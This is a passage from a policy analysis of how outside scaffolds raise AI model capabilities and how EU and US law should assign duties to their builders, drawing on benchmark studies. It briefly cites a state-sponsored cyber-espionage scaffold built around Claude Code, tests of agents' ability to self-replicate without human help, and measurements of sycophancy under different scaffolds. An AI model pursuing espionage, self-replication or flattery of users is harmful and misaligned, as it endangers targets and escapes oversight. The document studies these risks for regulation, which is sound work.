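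The original provider must still help the new provider by sharing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the requirements for providers of high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

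*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants from their CVs. The tool's purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, although the company hasn't changed the model or made it more capable.

Schnurr's main criticism is that these rules need a baseline that general-purpose systems don't have. A regulator decides whether a change to a high-risk system is substantial by comparing the change with the assessment the provider did before selling the system, and nobody has done such an assessment for a general chat system. If a company gives all its staff an AI assistant, and the hiring department starts using it to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates, it is hard to say when the purpose changed.

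Agents make this worse. Suppose a provider adds planning and outside tools to a general system and connects it to a company's records. The agent might then take part in a hiring decision while carrying out a broader task, even though nobody decided to use it for hiring. Schnurr thinks the rule about a changed purpose is badly suited to this, because the purpose comes from what the agent does. The Commission's draft guidelines address some of these cases. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that they cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose.

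CERRE also finds that an outside company has no direct duty to tell the original provider that it has modified the system. A provider with thousands of customers may therefore owe help to companies it has never heard of. Apple and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or input to CERRE's series, and some of its advice, such as keeping routine updates out of the rules, would suit them, but the missing duty to notify is a real gap. The paper came out before the amendments were final. The amendments specify what help the original provider owes, which was one of CERRE's requests, but they don't add a duty to notify.

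### Between the model rules and the system rules

M's scaffold may not be covered by either of these two sets of rules. Its author's duties depend on how M and the scaffold reach the user, and hardly at all on the 25 points.

If the author publishes the code for free and users download M separately, the author probably has no duties. The Commission's test for modifiers doesn't apply, because the author hasn't changed M's weights or used any training compute. The author may not be supplying an AI system either, since the code does nothing without a model. Article 25 requires companies that supply parts for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on what information and help they will give, but it exempts people who publish tools under a free and open-source licence.

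If the author instead sells M and the scaffold together as a coding agent, the author is a system provider. Hacker and Holweg point out that the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models don't apply to system providers. Unless the product is high-risk, its provider has only basic duties, such as transparency, and doesn't have to find out whether M can now break into a hospital's network.

If the author sells the same package for screening job applicants, the full high-risk rules will apply from December 2027. The provider will have to manage risks, document the system and arrange human oversight. Those duties address serious problems such as unfair rejections, but they have little to do with what made M more dangerous.

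The coding agent matters most here, and the high-risk rules don't cover it because coding isn't a listed use. The Commission could designate M, but that would put the duties back on the developer. To put them on the author, the EU would have to adopt something like consequence scanning or create a new duty for providers of systems that are much more capable than the models inside them.

Dividing a product among several companies widens the gap. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from separate vendors. One estimates how risky surgery is for each patient, and two others use its rating to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarms after the operation. A routine update to the first system changes what its ratings mean, so the other two may start to work badly even though they are unchanged. No vendor has made a substantial modification. M's score could rise in the same way if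 one person wrote the scaffold, another added a search tool and a third supplied a fine-tune. A duty on "the builder" would cover the combination only if it fell on whoever put the parts together.

### Too many builders, and too few names

The practical objection is that there are far too many builders to regulate. Williams and colleagues report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations to 18,000 during 2023. If one in a thousand of the models on Hugging Face required a safety file, the regulator would receive more than 900 files, whereas the EU's Code of Practice was drafted with only a handful of developers in mind.

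Hacker and Holweg make the economic version of this objection, even though they favour some duties for builders. The law should usually put a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. When a thousand companies build on one model, it is often cheaper for the developer to add a safeguard once than for each company to add its own. This argument is convincing for safeguards inside the model, such as refusing to help with chemical weapons, but not for a scaffold that someone writes after the release.

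A sensible law would therefore cover very few builders. It could apply only to products for coding, AI research, cybersecurity or biology, and only if the builder sells them or has many users. Full duties would begin only after a large gain. This creates a small circular problem, since builders have to run tests to learn whether the duties apply to them. At the earlier limit of $1,000 per benchmark run, testing M on six benchmarks with and without the scaffold would cost up to $12,000, which a company selling a security product can afford. If the scaffold works with twenty models, the cost could reach $240,000, so the law should let the builder test only the two or three strongest.

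A student who publishes a scaffold for free would be exempt under this rule, even though the scaffold would be just as powerful as a company's. The regulator could test such scaffolds itself once they became popular. That would be fairer than billing the student, but the regulator would then carry the duty for some of the most widely used tools.

Anonymity is harder to deal with, because somebody can publish a scaffold under an invented name from a country where the regulator has no power. Malicious builders won't comply in any case. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber espionage in the autumn of 2025. No registration rule would have made that group file a test report. At best, the developer of a hosted model can close such a group's accounts.

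Duties on honest builders still have some value against dishonest ones. An attacker can save months of work by downloading a well-made public scaffold, so if reputable companies test their security agents and hold back the most dangerous functions, attackers have to build more themselves. The developer of a hosted model can also check who its customers are. EU law similarly requires companies that sell chemicals usable in bombs to verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. For open-weight models, the sites that host the files may be the only businesses a regulator can identify. Williams and colleagues leave it to later research whether those sites should have duties too.

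The remaining objection is that builders may not have the access they need. A company that builds on a hosted model can send it text and read the replies, but it can't inspect the weights or retrain the model to refuse dangerous requests. It may not know what safety tests the developer ran, and it could weaken a safeguard without noticing. These limits matter more for reducing a danger than for finding it, since anyone who can run M with the scaffold can measure whether the score is 40 or 65. Because M is open-weight, companies that build on it also have the weights, though not necessarily the skill to use them.

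The natural answer is to make the developer share what it knows. American law requires the maker of a food additive to supply directions for its safe use, so that food companies know how much they can add. A model's developer could likewise publish its test results, known failures, and the limits within which its safety argument holds. If the developer of a regulated model had shown that it was safe up to a score of 55, a builder whose scaffold reached 50 could rely on that work and file a short report. A builder whose scaffold reached 65 would know that the developer's assurance no longer applied, and would have to do a new assessment or limit the product.

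That arrangement works only if the developer has already assessed its model. M's developer has no safety argument to share, because the EU never required one. The scaffold's author would have to produce the first serious assessment of M and pay for it alone. A law could reduce the burden by requiring smaller developers to publish basic test results and known failures, which M's developer, a startup, could probably manage. For the rest of the assessment, the scaffold's author would need help from the regulator or would have to sell a weaker product.

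## How much outside tools raise a model's capability

If scaffolds add little to a model, or if what they add soon stops mattering, a fixed status does little harm. M's jump from 40 to 65 is only an example, so it doesn't show whether real gains are that large. Researchers and companies have measured many real gains, but only some of them came from scaffolds that outsiders built after the model's release, which are the ones the law has to decide about.

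### Converting a gain into training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test may be a bigger advance than ten points on a test of general knowledge. To compare improvements across tests, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement as each of a range of techniques, including scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. They call this amount the compute-equivalent gain.

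M was trained with 8×10^24 operations and scores 65 with the scaffold. The scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is the training compute an efficiently trained model of the same family would need to score 65 without a scaffold, divided by M's training compute. If a larger sibling trained with 4×10^25 operations scores 65 by itself, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published experiments, which rarely include the exact comparison model that the calculation needs. They usually estimated a minimum gain by finding a small, improved model that beat a larger, plain one. For example, researchers at Meta fine-tuned GPT-J, another group's open-weight model, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The result, Toolformer, beat GPT-3 on mathematics and factual questions. GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those questions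 was more than 20-fold.

Some estimates of the gain come from a trend instead. On one mathematics benchmark, about 200 times more training compute raised the score by 20 points, while a better way of checking answers raised it by 8. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The fine-tuning they required usually used less than 1% of the original training compute. For M, 1% is 8×10^22 operations, or about $56,000 at the prices used earlier for its training run. An outsider would have to use about 33 times that much compute to meet the European Commission's one-third indicator for a new provider. Running costs varied far more, from no increase per answer for some techniques to an increase of 100 times or more for others.

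Taken at face value, these figures make M's exemption look fragile. A gain of only 1.25 times would let M perform like a model trained with 10^25 operations, the EU threshold. A fivefold gain would let it perform like a model trained with 4×10^25 operations, and a 12.5-fold gain like one trained with 10^26, the American threshold.

Davidson and colleagues use rough estimates that put GPT-3.5's training at about 2×10^24 operations, well below the EU's present threshold, and GPT-4's at about 2×10^25, above it. After GPT-3.5's release, outside researchers built LATS, a scaffold that explores several possible solutions, tests them and uses the failures to guide the next attempt. On one set of short programming tasks, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with basic prompting, using about 80 times the usual computing per answer.

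### Why the law can't count these operations

A regulator still couldn't count a compute-equivalent gain toward M's training total, because the extra operations never took place and each gain is measured on a single benchmark. Toolformer's gain was a factor of more than 20 on factual questions, more than 7 on another set of questions, and about 1 on translation, which means no improvement. If M had the same gains, its "equivalent" compute would be above 1.6×10^26 operations on the first test (over both thresholds), above 5.6×10^25 on the second, and about 8×10^24 on the third (under both).

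Gains from different techniques don't simply multiply. Two independent fivefold gains would combine into a 25-fold gain, but two scaffolds that both help a model find its mistakes will mostly find the same ones. Davidson and colleagues estimated the effect of combining fine-tuning with a majority vote among many answers in Minerva, a mathematical version of Google's PaLM model. Adding the vote raised the estimated gain from 5-fold to 6-fold on one mathematics benchmark, and from 1,700-fold to 1.2-million-fold on another. They consider some of these numbers implausible and suspect that combining techniques usually brings diminishing returns.

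The figure of 1.2 million comes from a weakness in the measure. If more training hardly improves a score, any technique that improves it will seem equivalent to an enormous amount of extra training compute. The measure also fails for many agents, because a model without tools can't browse the web or run code, however long its developer trains it. And researchers tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their own technique does best.

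The survey is therefore good evidence that cheap changes can sometimes matter as much as a much larger training run, but it can't establish which side of a legal threshold M falls on. It is also old. In 2023, step-by-step reasoning was still a prompting technique that users added, whereas developers now train models to do it.

### Poetiq's scaffold for Gemini 3 Pro

The closest real match to M's case comes from late 2025 results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the test, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at a cost of $0.81 per puzzle. With a scaffold from Poetiq, an outside company, the same model scored 54% at about $31 per puzzle. The scaffold added 23 points without changing the weights, at about 38 times the cost.

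The scaffold runs what ARC Prize calls a refinement loop. In such a loop, the model writes a candidate rule, the software checks it against the example grids, and the result guides the next attempt. The puzzles suit this method because each comes with examples that show whether a rule is wrong.

Gemini 3 Deep Think was Google's own version of the model that spent more computing on each puzzle. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), it scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle. An outsider had therefore got a higher score from Google's model than Google did with Deep Think, for less than half the price.

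Poetiq announced the scaffold's results on 20 November 2025, two days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq is unlikely to have built the system from scratch in two days, so much of it probably existed before the model's release. Poetiq also reported similar accuracy with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about twice the cost per puzzle. A scaffold that works with several models can be ready before the next model is released, so M's six-month gap between release and scaffold may be longer than a regulator should expect.

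### A 30-point gap that came from the developer

The largest recent gaps are less relevant to outsiders than they seem. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so a model must explore, work out the goal and remember what it has learned. ARC Prize runs models in the same standard scaffold for every company, and in a "Provider Adapter", which uses the model developer's own features for managing long tasks. The table gives results from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

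| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard scaffold with 81.2%, so the choice of setup also affects which model appears strongest.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how such gaps arise. In July 2026 the benchmark's official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that replaces a long history with a summary. Sol's score on the public games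 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI designed these features, so the gain didn't come from an outsider. At least for GPT-6 Astra, it didn't come after release either, because OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, already includes the 99.9% score. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the scaffold's role, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and the standard scaffold removes it. If M had scored 40 only because the tester's software kept deleting its plans, part of the later rise to 65 would correct a bad measurement.

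The size of the gap also depends on the model's reasoning effort setting. At its highest effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 98.6% with the adapter, a difference of about 36 points. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, a difference of about 80 points. A better scaffold also needn't cost more. According to ARC Prize's figures, GPT-6 Astra's best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best run without it.

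### The same model in different coding scaffolds

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, gives more evidence about ordinary outside tools. It contains 500 real problems from public Python projects. A model writes a fix, and the project's own tests determine whether it works. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold alone changes scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. In a separate review of the benchmark, Epoch AI concludes that the scaffold affects results as much as the model's raw capabilities do.

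These figures show that a regulator's choice among ordinary, widely used scaffolds could change a model's score by 10 points or more, even if nobody builds anything new. They don't show how much a scaffold adds to a bare model, because they compare one scaffold with another. The scaffolds also come from both developers and outsiders, and some are older than the models.

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, studied open-weight models in four coding scaffolds. They built software that passes messages between a scaffold and a model it wasn't designed for, so they could test the same model in all four. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and by three versions that other groups fine-tuned for coding after its release.

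| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B as released | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego fine-tune | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA fine-tune | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 fine-tune | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |

In OpenHands, a popular open-source scaffold, the fine-tunes gained between 21 and 25 points, about as much as M gains from its scaffold. But in OpenCode, the SWE-Lego version's solve rate was 10 points lower than the original model's, because the scaffold couldn't parse most of its tool calls. A regulator that tested only in OpenCode would conclude that this fine-tune had weakened the model.

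Thangarajah and colleagues attribute most of the differences between scaffolds to fine-tuning, since the original models' scores vary less than those of the fine-tuned versions. But the original Qwen3-32B still scored between 8% and 29% depending on the scaffold, so an outside builder who trains nothing can change its score by up to 21 percentage points through the choice of scaffold.

Thangarajah and colleagues tested how planning affects a smaller coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, running in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. The model solved 42.8% of the problems without a planning stage, 48.2% when it first wrote its own plan, and 57.8% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the plan. The researchers credit the full 15-point gain to the plan's quality, but the planning stage also allowed up to 500 extra rounds of reading the code. Both kinds of plan had that allowance, so the 9.6-point difference between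 them is a fairer estimate of what a better plan adds.

That gain also needed a second, stronger model. An outside builder could similarly pay for access to a hosted model that writes plans for M. The result would reflect what the two models can do together, and M's developer could hardly reproduce it by testing M alone.

Thangarajah and colleagues then fine-tuned the coding model on records of 576 problems that another model had planned and solved in Claude Code. They report gains of 13 points in Claude Code, 3.4 in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-swe-agent. Those figures compare the fine-tuned model using a plan with the original model using none. When both models write plans, the gains are 7.6, 2.0 and 5.2 points. The fine-tuned model therefore improved in the two scaffolds it wasn't trained on, but by less than in Claude Code.

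One objection to all these coding results is that the models may have seen the problems before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommends a replacement. Contamination is a bigger problem when comparing models than when comparing scaffolds around one model, because the weights and anything memorised in them stay the same across scaffolds. It could still make a fine-tuned model look better than it is if the fine-tuning data included the test problems. Thangarajah and colleagues used training data that its creators had screened for such overlap.

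### Do the gains last?

On ARC-AGI-2, no outsider's lead lasted long. During 2025 two independent researchers, Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang, built scaffolds that searched through many candidate solutions and kept improving the best ones. A forum analysis, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov '25)* (2025), shows Gemini 3 Pro scoring far higher than both. Poetiq's scaffold then raised Gemini's score to 54%. In December, the month after Poetiq's announcement, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% and the standard GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, according to IntuitionLabs. GPT-5.1 had scored 17.6%. A regulator that retested models every six months could have missed the whole period when Poetiq's scaffold was ahead.

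The scores don't show that OpenAI trained the scaffold's technique into its model, because a better model may solve the puzzles in another way. ARC Prize suspects that familiarity with the test also helped recent models. In one check, Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning used the puzzles' usual colour names, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned the test.

The fine-tuned coding model is better evidence of absorption. Working from its own plans, it solved 55.8% of the problems, almost the same as the 56.0% that the original model solved with plans from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples had put much of the benefit of the outside plans into the weights. OpenAI's two settings show another kind of absorption, in which the developer's own service now includes memory management that a scaffold might otherwise provide. ARC Prize expects general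 improvements to scaffolds to move "behind the API" in this way, so that customers get them without building anything.

Scaffolds can remain useful when a new model is released. The Decoder reports that Poetiq's system reached 75% on ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.2, without any adjustment for that model. The scaffold apparently added a lot, though the exact gain is uncertain because the official score came from a different set of puzzles. Faisal reports that by December 2026 four teams in the annual competition had passed 85%, and the test no longer separated the strongest systems. When scores are already that high, a scaffold can't add many points even if it makes a model much more useful on harder problems.

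On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher with the adapter than on the standard scaffold, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points higher. Both models scored near the maximum with the adapter, so the gap was smaller for GPT-6.2 Astra only because it did better on the standard scaffold.

Calling the gain "brief" can also be misleading, because M keeps its extra 25 points even after a newer model catches up and the scaffold loses its lead. Absorption therefore weakens the case for moving M into the class under a relative bar. Under a fixed bar it changes little, except that M becomes a less important source of danger once many newer models score 65 without help.

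### Whether a scaffold needs a strong model

Some evidence suggests that outside tools help strong models most. Davidson and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting usually helped large models more than small ones, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. ARC Prize reports, as a new finding, that refinement loops built around commercial models released in late 2025 are useful. But Epoch AI finds that the choice of scaffold matters more for weaker models.

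Both findings can be true because scaffolds help in different ways. A clear format for tool calls can prevent mistakes that a weak model would make but a strong one wouldn't. A long loop of attempts and corrections helps only if the model sometimes finds a right answer and can use error messages. Goemans and colleagues similarly expect simple aids to matter less as models improve.

The earlier example of five independent attempts shows why models with middling success rates often gain the most. M's success rate rose from 40% to about 92%, but a model that solves the task 1% of the time would reach only about 5%. One that already solves it 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points.

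The same model can be in the middle for one task and near the bottom for another. With a scaffold, M might gain 50 points at repairing ordinary software and almost nothing at a difficult research problem. This is a problem for a law that relies on a compute threshold, because models just below it may be the ones that scaffolds improve most on moderately difficult tasks. A scaffold that adds 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro also may not add 23 to M.

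### From benchmarks to the dangers in the law

None of these tests measures whether a model could help cause mass casualties, attacks on critical infrastructure or loss of human control, the kinds of harm that the heavier duties are meant to prevent. ARC Prize describes the refinement scaffolds it had seen by the end of 2025 as domain-specific, and says that the games in ARC-AGI-3 don't represent the complexity of the real world. The Decoder reports an observer's objection that Poetiq's approach might not work outside the ARC puzzles. A 23-point gain on those puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a tool would make a model more capable of helping someone build chemical weapons.

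Benchmark gains can shrink in practice, even within the same field. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review fixes written by AI agents. It concluded that the maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass the benchmark's tests. The reviews covered 95 of the 500 problems and didn't compare scaffolds. They are still a reason for caution about any scaffold that retries until the tests pass, since retrying can raise the score much more than the quality of the code.

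That warning is less reassuring for some dangers. A maintainer wants code that other people can read and build on for years, while an attacker may need code that works only once. A scaffold that produces ugly but functioning programs could therefore be much more useful to a criminal than to a software company. The cost of running it also matters less to someone with a single valuable target. A thousand attempts at Poetiq's $31 each would cost $31,000, far less than the $5.6 million for M's training run.

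According to ARC Prize, current AI works reliably when the model already knows enough about the field and the task provides a result that software can check. Much security work provides such a result, because a program either fails under a test or keeps running, and the scaffold can feed that result back within seconds. Biological work often doesn't, since a real check may require a laboratory and weeks of waiting. This suggests that a scaffold with planning and repeated attempts is more likely to increase M's danger in computer security than in biology, although a scaffold that searches specialist literature could still help with biological work.

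Older tests show that progress on general tasks can outpace progress on dangerous abilities. In 2023, LATS lifted GPT-3.5 past GPT-4 on short programming tasks. That same year, researchers tested four agents on skills that an AI system would need to survive and copy itself without human help. Davidson and colleagues report that the agents could generally handle the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a set of files, but that none could complete harder ones, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet. Agents have improved so much since then that these results don't describe current models, but a regulator who knew only the programming scores would have overestimated the agents tested in 2023. For M, a score of 65 on a general index is a good reason to run tests for particular dangers with the new scaffold, but it is a poor substitute for those tests.

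## Whether the gain belongs to the model, and whether its developer can see it

M scores 40 on its own and 65 with an outsider's scaffold, and its weights are identical in both tests. Whether the extra 25 points belong to M depends partly on what people mean by "capability" and partly on facts that can be tested by experiment. Even if they do, M's developer can act on the gain only if it can find out about it, which depends heavily on how it released the model.

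### An old ability or a new system

People who credit the gain to the model point out that M itself produces the plans, the code and the corrections. The same scaffold with a model that can't write working code would run for hours and produce nothing useful. In their view, M already had the ability in January, and the scaffold only brought it out.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) offers some evidence consistent with this. It tested five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores and finding one fact in a long patient history. For two of the four kinds of task, it separated how often a model submitted an answer from how good its answers were. Switching scaffolds changed the answer rate by up to 54 percentage points. On questions that a model answered in every scaffold, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points, so much of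 the apparent gain in skill came from getting the model to submit an answer.

The opposing argument is that almost any ability could be called "latent". If a scaffold contains a chess engine, a model that can pass moves to it will beat grandmasters, but that doesn't show that the model could always play chess that well. Similarly, a search tool supplies facts that the weights may not contain. On this view, M with the scaffold is a new system, and the score belongs to that system rather than to M alone.

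*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses this view as B = f(M, S, C), where B is the behaviour that users see, M is the model, S is everything built around it, and C is the setting, including who the users and supervisors are. The paper gives the hypothetical example of two hospitals using the same model. One sends a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other uses a scaffold that makes the model first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. The weights are identical, so testing them alone cannot show which hospital gets the more careful answer.

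That argument is sound, but it is about what a tester can infer and doesn't settle whether the ability belongs to the model. Both hospitals' models may be equally able to ask about allergies. But the chess engine example shows that some gains come from outside the model.

The two accounts lead to different legal results. If the ability was in M all along, M belonged in the heavier class from its release in January, and the earlier score of 40 was a poor measurement. If M and the scaffold together are a new system, that system can enter the heavier class while M alone stays outside it, and somebody has to be responsible for the new system. Lawmakers could still make M's developer responsible, for instance because it earns money whenever customers run the scaffold on its servers.

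### Separating the model from the scaffold

Testing M before and after a scaffold is added can't show where the gain came from. To find out, a regulator needs to test several models in each of several scaffolds. In this invented example, N is the leading model and L is a weak one.

| Model | No scaffold | Reference scaffold | New scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 40 | 48 | 65 | 51 |
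| N | 60 | 66 | 72 | 66 |
| L | 20 | 30 | 31 | 27 |
| Average | 40 | 48 | 56 | 48 |

The overall average is 48. M averages 51, so its model effect is +3. The new scaffold averages 56, so its scaffold effect is +8. If the two effects added up, M with the new scaffold would score 48 + 3 + 8 = 59. It scores 65, and the remaining 6 points are the interaction, which measures how well this scaffold suits this model.

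The new scaffold adds 16 points to the average model and 25 to M. A regulator could therefore treat 16 points as the scaffold's usual contribution and the other 9 as the result of pairing it with M. L gains 11 points, but it gains almost as many from the reference scaffold, which supports the claim that the new scaffold needs a model able to use it. The regulator can't use this arithmetic to assign the 9 points to either party, because they disappear if either M or the scaffold is replaced.

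It can also show how much of the variation in the table comes from each source. Squaring the effects and adding them up attributes 83% of the variation to the models, 14% to the scaffolds and 3% to the interaction. But without L, a very weak model, the models' share falls to 46% and the scaffolds' rises to 47%. A law that relied on such percentages would have to specify which models to include in the experiment.

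The medical study fills in a table like this one with real results, running every combination three times for a total of 8,025 attempts. On average, Wang and colleagues attribute 58% of the variation to the model, 12% to the scaffold, 12% to the interaction between the two and 18% to differences between repeated runs. No scaffold was best for every model. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B completed none of the browser tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, but 26% in Anthropic's Claude Code. A developer that tests its model only in its own scaffold can therefore underestimate what the model can do.

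Repeated runs matter because small tests are noisy. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching between two scaffold settings lowered GPT-4o's score from 67% to 40% on 15 customer-service tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 73% to 87% between two identical runs of one test. A regulator that ran each combination of model and scaffold only once could easily mistake a lucky score for a sign that the two work well together.

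### One model, several correct scores

M's scores of 40, 48 and 65 can all be accurate, because each describes what M did under different conditions. Even to test a "bare" model, someone must choose a prompt, a length limit and a rule for reading its answers.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used results from 22 agent benchmarks to measure how well rankings hold up when test conditions change. A score of 1 means that a ranking would survive such a change, and 0 means that it provides no lasting information. For the nine benchmarks analysed most closely, rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of models alone, which should hold whatever the scaffold, scored between 0.15 and 0.84.

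A simplified version of their formula explains the difference:

Reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(match)/scaffolds + V(tasks)/tasks]

V(model) is the variation due to lasting differences between models, V(match) is the variation due to some scaffolds suiting some models better, and V(tasks) is the variation due to the choice of tasks. Suppose these are 4, 4 and 100. With one scaffold and 100 tasks, reliability is 4/(4 + 4 + 1), or 0.44. A million tasks would raise it only to 0.50, because adding tasks doesn't reduce the variation from V(match). Four scaffolds with 100 tasks would raise it to 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or 0.67.

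Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Their estimates are uncertain because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. They also warn that a reliable ranking doesn't guarantee reliable scores, which is a problem for a law that uses a fixed threshold score of 60.

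The legal yardstick should therefore follow from what the law is trying to find out.

| Yardstick | M | N | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 40 | 60 | What the developer released | Misses most work that needs tools |
| Reference scaffold | 48 | 66 | How models compare under shared conditions | May suit some models badly |
| Best public scaffold | 65 | 72 | What a determined user can do today | Changes whenever someone publishes a better one |

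With a bar at 60, only the best public scaffold puts M in the heavier class. N enters under all three yardsticks.

Companies dispute whether a reference scaffold is neutral. Two settings tripled the score of OpenAI's model on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and OpenAI complained that a benchmark always measures the surrounding set-up as well as the model. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard set-up without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. They disagreed mainly about whether that set-up used an older type of connection that lacked features OpenAI's model relied on. Both sides have a point, since identical conditions can still suit one model better than another. ARC Prize now reports results with its standard scaffold separately from results with the developer's features, because the two measure different things.

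Picking the public scaffold with the highest test score also tends to overstate what M can do. Suppose 20 scaffolds all give M a true score of 57, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the 20 results will average almost 61, which puts M above the bar through luck. The regulator can correct this by retesting the winning scaffold on new questions.

The best scaffold may not be a well-known one. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, reports 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, against a listed score of 30.16%, though the two figures may come from different sets of games. An adapted version of the popular scaffold OpenClaw scored 5.2% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. A regulator that tested models only with the scaffolds most people use could miss the larger gain.

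A rule that compares models with one another works best with a reference scaffold, preferably more than one. A rule about absolute danger has more reason to use the best public scaffold, since an attacker can download it. A law could use both kinds of scaffold, but it would have to state which score determines the model's regulatory status.

### "Safety Under Scaffolding"

Scaffolds also change how safely a model behaves. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put questions to six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Llama 4, in four set-ups:

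- The model answered directly.
- A scaffold called ReAct let the model reason in steps and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search.
- A critic, which was the same model with different instructions, reviewed the answer and allowed one revision.
- A "map-reduce" scaffold had the model split the question into parts, answer them separately and combine the results.

The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether models refuse the right requests. Gringras registered the hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 scored answers.

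Direct answers were safe 75.9% of the time. The rate was nearly the same with ReAct (75.1%) and the critic (75.0%), but fell to 68.6% with map-reduce, about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The rate fell partly because most of the questions were multiple-choice and the map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the options when it split a question up. When Gringras restored the options on a set of 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and Llama 4 recovered none of it.

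In a separate experiment, changing matched questions from multiple-choice to open-ended raised scores by about 5 points for bias and 20 for sycophancy. A safety score therefore depends on details unrelated to the model's weights. Gringras scored the two formats differently, so the higher scores don't show that the models themselves became safer.

The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. With the map-reduce scaffold, the share of cases in which Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. A regulator that approved this scaffold after testing it with Llama 4 would have missed the large decline in Opus.

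Gringras attributes 0.5% of the variation in answers to the scaffold and another 0.5% to its interaction with the model, compared with 15.1% to the choice of benchmark. The first two shares aren't comparable with the 12% that Wang and colleagues found for each, because Gringras divided up the variation among individual safe-or-unsafe answers, and most of that variation remained unexplained, while Wang and colleagues averaged over many tasks first. In the most extreme case, the choice of set-up moved DeepSeek V3.2's truthfulness score by 47.5 points.

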